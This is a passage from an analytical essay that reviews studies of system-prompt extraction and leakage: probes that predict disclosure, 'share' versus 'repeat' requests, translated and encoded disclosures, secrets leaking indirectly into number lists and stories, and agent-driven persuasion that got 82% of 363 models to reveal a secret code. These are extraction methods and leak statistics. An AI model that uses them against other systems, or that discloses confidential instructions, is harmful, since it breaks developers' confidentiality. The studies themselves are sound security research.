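Public statements by a developer can help, but they may be incomplete. In February 2025, SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the security company Wallarm claimed to have extracted the full system prompt of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. But DeepSeek's documentation for its R1 model says the official website and app use no system prompt, apart from two special prompts for uploaded files and web searches. Both claims could be true if Wallarm had questioned a different model. For a later version of R1, DeepSeek gives a two-line system prompt containing the assistant's name, its maker and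 the date. If that version produced a page of detailed rules, most of them would have had to come from somewhere other than the prompt.

A model's account of where a text came from is no more reliable. In September 2026, Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). It described detailed rules that were not in the published system prompt. When asked about this, it replied that the rules came from additional blocks of text in its context that Anthropic had not published.

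Willison accepted Fable 5.1's explanation, and it may well be right, because Anthropic acknowledges that it leaves some versions of its prompts unpublished. But Claude Opus 4.5 had also attributed a text to its system message, and that text was really in its weights. The published prompt for the previous model, Fable 5, contained guidance on the same tool, so Fable 5.1 might have learned something about it in training, and its explanation alone cannot rule this out.

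### Using an altered prompt as a control

The earlier test with an altered published prompt would help resolve these cases. A researcher could replace 20 details in the prompt, such as dates, numbers and product names, with equally plausible ones. She would then ask the model for its prompt with the altered version in the context, with the original, and with neither.

Altered details in the answer would suggest that the model copied from its context, while original details would suggest that it recalled the prompt from training. If the answer contained neither version of most details, it would be an invented prompt or a very loose paraphrase. Testing the model with no system prompt would help distinguish these last two, because an invented prompt should look much the same whether or not there is a real one.

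xAI had published Grok's system prompt, so Grok could in principle have reproduced it closely from training. If someone gave Grok an altered version and it reproduced the alterations, recall from training would no longer be a good explanation for its accuracy.

Most of the texts that Zheng and colleagues recovered are too general to contain 20 checkable details, so it would be better to test the developer's name. The researcher could give Step3 a system prompt stating that Hazel Street Bakery had made it, then repeat the five kinds of request. If Step3 named the bakery every time, that would show that it uses its context when the context contains an answer, and its earlier claims that DeepSeek made it would suggest that no prompt had named StepFun. If it still named DeepSeek, its answers about its developer would not indicate what its prompt said. A developer may have trained a model to keep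 its real name whatever its prompt says, but that would not explain why Step3 named the wrong company.

Testing without a prompt is easiest on models with public weights, which made up more than half of the 41. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models and inspect every token they receive, including any default message from the chat template. Running the consistency test on them with an empty context would give the missing rate in Bayes' rule. The same setup could show whether gpt-oss invents a farmer when nobody has given it a role.

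With a private model, outsiders can change only the text they supply, and the provider may still be adding hidden text. They can detect some of it by asking about details that change after training, as Willison did with the date. To test the rest, the provider would have to change the hidden text and see whether the model's answers changed too.

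## Does the model represent what it is disclosing before it writes?

A model reads the customer's whole request before it writes the first word of its reply. By then, its internal activations may already indicate whether it is about to disclose its system prompt. If they also indicated that this text was a system prompt, the model would have identified the text before copying any of it.

*I've Decided to Leak* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict disclosures from these activations. The predictions were good, but what the probes detected is much less clear.

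### Predicting a disclosure

Dong and colleagues paired each of 212 system prompts from a public collection, averaging about 70 words, with 44 requests for the prompt. Four models answered every combination 17 times, 16 of them with some randomness in the choice of tokens. An answer counted as a disclosure if it revealed the main contents of the prompt, even in translation or as character codes. The researchers measured word overlap, then had another language model check the remaining answers for translated or encoded text. On 500 answers that they had labeled by hand, this procedure made 8 mistakes, compared with 31 for word overlap alone.

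GPT-4o disclosed the prompt at least once in 37% of the combinations, Qwen-2.5-32B in 46%, Qwen-2.5-7B in 47% and Llama-3.1-8B in 66%. The rates for single answers were lower, for example 29% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 47% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe needs access to a model's activations, so Dong and colleagues trained probes only on the three open models. Each probe reads *h*, a list of numbers describing the model's internal state at the last token before the reply, and calculates

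> ŷ = σ(W · h + b)

Here W is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from examples. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the model will disclose its prompt at least once.

A probe's score is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher number to a randomly chosen combination that led to a disclosure than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The table gives the results for system prompts and requests that Dong and colleagues kept out of training.

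| Model | New prompts | New requests | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

Probes with random weights averaged between 0.50 and 0.56 on the same tests, so the trained probes had clearly learned something, but random weights are a weak baseline. A classifier that used only the words of the request would have been a stronger one, because some requests worked far better than others. Across the four models, the most successful request obtained 750 of a possible 848 prompts and the least successful obtained 23. A probe could do well on new system prompts by detecting which requests were likely to succeed, without using any information about the prompts themselves. Even the test in which both the requests and the system prompts were new contained only eight requests, each combined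 with 42 prompts.

Another experiment suggests that the probes did detect more than the request. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite five system prompts in ten ways each, then compared the probe's predictions for Qwen-2.5-7B with the number of disclosures. Every version was tested with the same 44 requests, yet the rank correlation was 0.849. One of the prompts asked the model to play a wise elderly woman who knows home remedies. The five versions that began with "Imagine" led to 397 to 462 disclosures, while the five that began with "Please" led to 228 to 338. All ten were system prompts, so this difference probably has little to do with whether the model recognized them as such.

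### Is it an intent?

Dong and colleagues use the term "prompt leakage intent" for what their probes detect. They define it as a hidden variable that drives the model to disclose its prompt, but their results support a weaker description.

The model's internal state at the end of a given request is the same every time, but the outcome often varies. For combinations of prompt and request where Qwen-2.5-7B disclosed its prompt at least once, about 61% of its answers did so. The state before the first word therefore did not determine whether the model would disclose its prompt, and "tendency" would be a more accurate word than "intent". The ordinary probe was also poor at telling strong tendencies from weak ones. On new prompts and requests, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.244 with the number of disclosures, and training the probe for ranking raised this to 0.481. Dong and colleagues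 also conclude that the tendency comes in degrees.

The probe may also be detecting only how the reply will begin. The model uses its state at the last token of the input to predict the first token of the reply. Refusals often begin with an apology, and disclosures often begin with a word such as "Sure". A probe could therefore predict many disclosures just by detecting that the reply won't begin with "I'm sorry". Comparing the probe's predictions with predictions based only on the model's first-token probabilities would show how much more the probe detects.

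A high score may also reflect readiness to comply with any request, rather than recognition of a system prompt. To test this, the bakery's customer could paste in the old leaflet and ask the assistant to repeat it. If the probe gave this request a high score too, it would be detecting readiness to repeat text, whereas a high score only when the text was the system prompt would mean that the probe carried information about what the text is. Dong and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

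Predicting the disclosure from the state also doesn't show that the state causes it. To show that, a researcher would have to change the state and see whether the answer changed, as Li and colleagues did with the internal mark for a model's own messages. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they are far from explaining the mechanism.

### Disclosures in translation

One test by Dong and colleagues helps to rule out an explanation. They selected seven requests that tended to produce translated or encoded disclosures and mixed them with ordinary questions. Qwen-2.5-7B disclosed its prompt at least once in 1,026 of the 1,484 combinations that used the seven requests. In about 350 of those, none of its answers shared much wording with the prompt, so it must have disclosed the contents in translation or as character codes.

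The probe predicted 89% of the 1,026 disclosures. Even if all its misses were among the 350, it still predicted about two-thirds of them.

Pure token copying cannot explain this result. To copy the bakery's prompt word for word, an assistant has to prepare to write "You", then "are", and so on, but none of those words will come next if it is about to reply in Chinese. A probe that detected only preparation for exact copying should therefore have missed the translated disclosures. The probe could instead have detected preparation to copy the prompt's meaning, which Feucht and colleagues traced to separate attention heads, or readiness to comply.

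The test would have been stronger if Dong and colleagues had trained the probe only on word-for-word disclosures. Its training data probably included some translated ones, and a linear probe can add up two unrelated signals, one for each kind. If a probe trained only on word-for-word disclosures also worked on translated ones, that would show that the two kinds share a signal.

### What the answers call the text

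The answers sometimes show what a model takes the text to be. Dong and colleagues print several answers to requests for a system prompt that begins "I want you to act as a gnomist" and asks for unusual hobbies. Some answers repeat it under the heading "System Prompt". Others introduce it with words such as "You asked me to act as a gnomist", as if the user had written it.

In the second kind of answer, the model reproduces much of the right text but names the wrong author. The prompt's style is a likely reason, since "I want you to" sounds like a user talking. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh role tags.

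In another answer, the model promises to repeat its instructions but repeats the user's own request instead. In yet another, it refuses to repeat its system prompt, then offers to keep suggesting unusual hobbies, which reveals what the prompt is about. Dong and colleagues chose these answers to illustrate different degrees of word overlap, so they don't show how common each kind is. But they show that a model can be ready to disclose its prompt and still be wrong about where it is or who wrote it.

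### Selective refusal

Some models refuse one request for their instructions but comply with another. Llama-2 seemed to do this when Liang and colleagues compared requests to share the instructions with requests to repeat them. The table shows the results for OpenAI's models on two measures of disclosure.

| Model | 12 tokens in a row, share | 12 tokens in a row, repeat | Full match, share | Full match, repeat |
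|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3% | 7% | 79% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 15% | 30% | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1% | 5% | 35% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 6% | 21% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 32% | 45% | 48% |

Liang and colleagues report that older models respond alike to direct requests and requests to repeat, while newer ones such as GPT-4 Turbo are consistently more vulnerable to requests to repeat. Their results only partly support this. By the full-match measure, both early 2023 versions of GPT-4 disclosed more when asked directly, and GPT-4 Turbo's three-point gap is well within the variation between runs. By the 12-token measure, every model disclosed more when asked to repeat, including the GPT-3.5 model they describe as responding alike to both.

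A full match need not be a complete copy, which is also clear from the figures. A complete copy of any prompt longer than 12 tokens would contain 12 matching tokens in a row, yet the first GPT-4 supposedly gave a full match in 79% of cases and a run of 12 in only 3%. Liang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 tends to rephrase its prompt, which would explain why long runs were rare but not why it got perfect scores.

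The pattern is clearer in some open models. Mistral-7B produced 12 matching tokens in 1% of cases when asked to share and 17% when asked to repeat. For Qwen-7B, the rates were 0% and 17%. So some models of that period did refuse selectively, even if the trend from old to new models is doubtful.

A model has to tell requests apart to refuse selectively, but it doesn't have to recognize the text. Suppose the bakery's assistant declines to share its instructions but writes out the same three lines when asked to repeat them. If it had recognized the lines as private, it should have withheld them both times, so the simplest explanation is that post-training taught it to refuse a certain kind of request. But it might also have recognized the lines both times and treated only one request as improper.

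A better test would keep the request the same and move the text from the system message to the customer's message. If the assistant repeated the text only when the customer had supplied it, the refusal would depend on where the text came from.

The absence of a refusal is just as hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues added a sentence to each system prompt telling Qwen-2.5-7B never to leak it. The share of combinations with at least one disclosure hardly changed, from 47.2% to 47.6%, and the rate for single answers fell only from 28.8% to 26.4%. Perhaps the model didn't connect "the system prompt" in that sentence with the text around it, or perhaps it did and followed the user anyway.

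### Influence without disclosure

A text in the context can also influence a model's output without being revealed in it. Influence here means only that the output would have been different with a different text in the context. If the influence depends on the text's status, it is evidence that the model has identified the text. The model discloses the text when its output reveals the content.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number in the system prompt and told them to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. Some denied having a secret, while others acknowledged having confidential instructions.

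Yet the number affected their answers to ordinary requests, such as requests for lists of random numbers. Fairoze and colleagues trained a second model on such answers, and it worked out every two-digit secret in the test for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered four-digit secrets completely in 82% of cases for Opus and 44% for Gemini. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, it did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

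Fairoze and colleagues attribute these traces to suppression, in which a model avoids the number it must protect. For a secret of *N* digits, they define

> suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10^(−N)

Here P(secret) is the share of the *N*-digit numbers in the model's answers that match the secret. If the secret is 42, a random two-digit number would match it 1% of the time. If only 0.2% of the model's numbers match, suppression is 0.8. Anyone who notices that 42 is unusually rare has a clue to the secret.

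Models that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Fairoze and colleagues note that the correlation comes mainly from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Among the three leaky models they compared separately, the correlation was too uncertain to mean much.

They also placed several numbers of the same length in the context and found that the second model could recover only the protected one. Its guesses about the others stayed at chance. This is evidence that the models identified the protected number as well as being influenced by it. Liu and Chu found that text usually becomes more likely to reappear merely because it is in the context, but here the models avoided only the protected number, so they must have been responding to its protected status.

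That status was "a number to protect" rather than "part of the system prompt". The secrecy instruction singled out the number, so a model could have obeyed it without knowing what a system prompt is. The instruction's wording mattered for Claude Opus 4.6. With a one-line instruction, the second model got 5% of the digits right, no better than guessing, but with a long confidentiality policy it got 64%. To test whether a message's role also matters, a researcher could protect one number in the system message and another in the user's message, using the same words, and see which one the model avoids more.

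Words left a trace in stories and other open-ended writing, while numbers left almost none. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word appeared in none of the stories. A model then read two stories written with different secret words and chose the one written with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time.

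The reader chose correctly 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5.4. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The percentages don't measure how many stories gave the word away. When the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the word itself, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials for Opus and one of 30 for GPT-5.4.

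Holtzman and West also tried leaving out the secrecy instruction. With Opus, the reader was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction. The word's influence on the stories is therefore no sign that Opus had registered that the word was secret.

Under a stronger instruction to avoid all associations with the word, the reader's accuracy for Opus fell to 25%, well below chance, because Opus now steered its stories away from the word. With "patience" as the secret, it described a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives too fast. The word still influenced the story, but the direction depended on the instruction, so Opus was treating the word as something to avoid. For GPT-5.4, accuracy fell to 9%, so someone who always reversed the reader's choice would have been right 91% of the time.

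Moving the secret from the system message to the user's message also made the stories easier to match in all five models that Holtzman and West compared, for example from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek V3.2. This could be because the models treat a developer's text differently from a user's, or because the move put the word closer to the writing task.

A secret word can also influence a model without leaving a visible sign in its output. With short jokes, the reader did no better than chance, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret word was. A story would have shown that the word was in the context.

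### How often current models disclose a secret

In late 2026, models still often revealed secrets when someone persistently tried to extract them. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested 363 models from OpenRouter, the service Zheng and colleagues had used. Each model's system prompt contained a code of 16 random letters and digits and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code.

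Serpa and colleagues counted a leak when the exact code appeared in an answer. Of the 363 models, 296 (82%) leaked at least once, 50 had no result yet, and the researchers had discarded the other 17. They do not claim that the 50 are secure, or that a model that leaked once would do so consistently.

This rate can't be compared with the 37% to 66% that Dong and colleagues found, because they counted combinations of a prompt and a request, while Serpa and colleagues counted models and kept trying. Their persistence also helps explain the difference from Fairoze and colleagues, who put the same five requests to every model without adapting them to the answers and saw no disclosures in 160 direct requests. The catalog that Serpa and colleagues tested also included many cheaper and more specialized models.

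The definition is strict in that an answer with one wrong character does not count. It also excludes invented prompts. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes of this kind, so a model that writes the right one must have taken it from its context.

A leaked code is therefore very good evidence that the model copied from its context, but weak evidence that it identified that context as a system prompt. The system prompt described the string as a secret code, so a model could find it from that description alone. It could reproduce all 16 characters without being able to tell whether the developer or the user had put them there.
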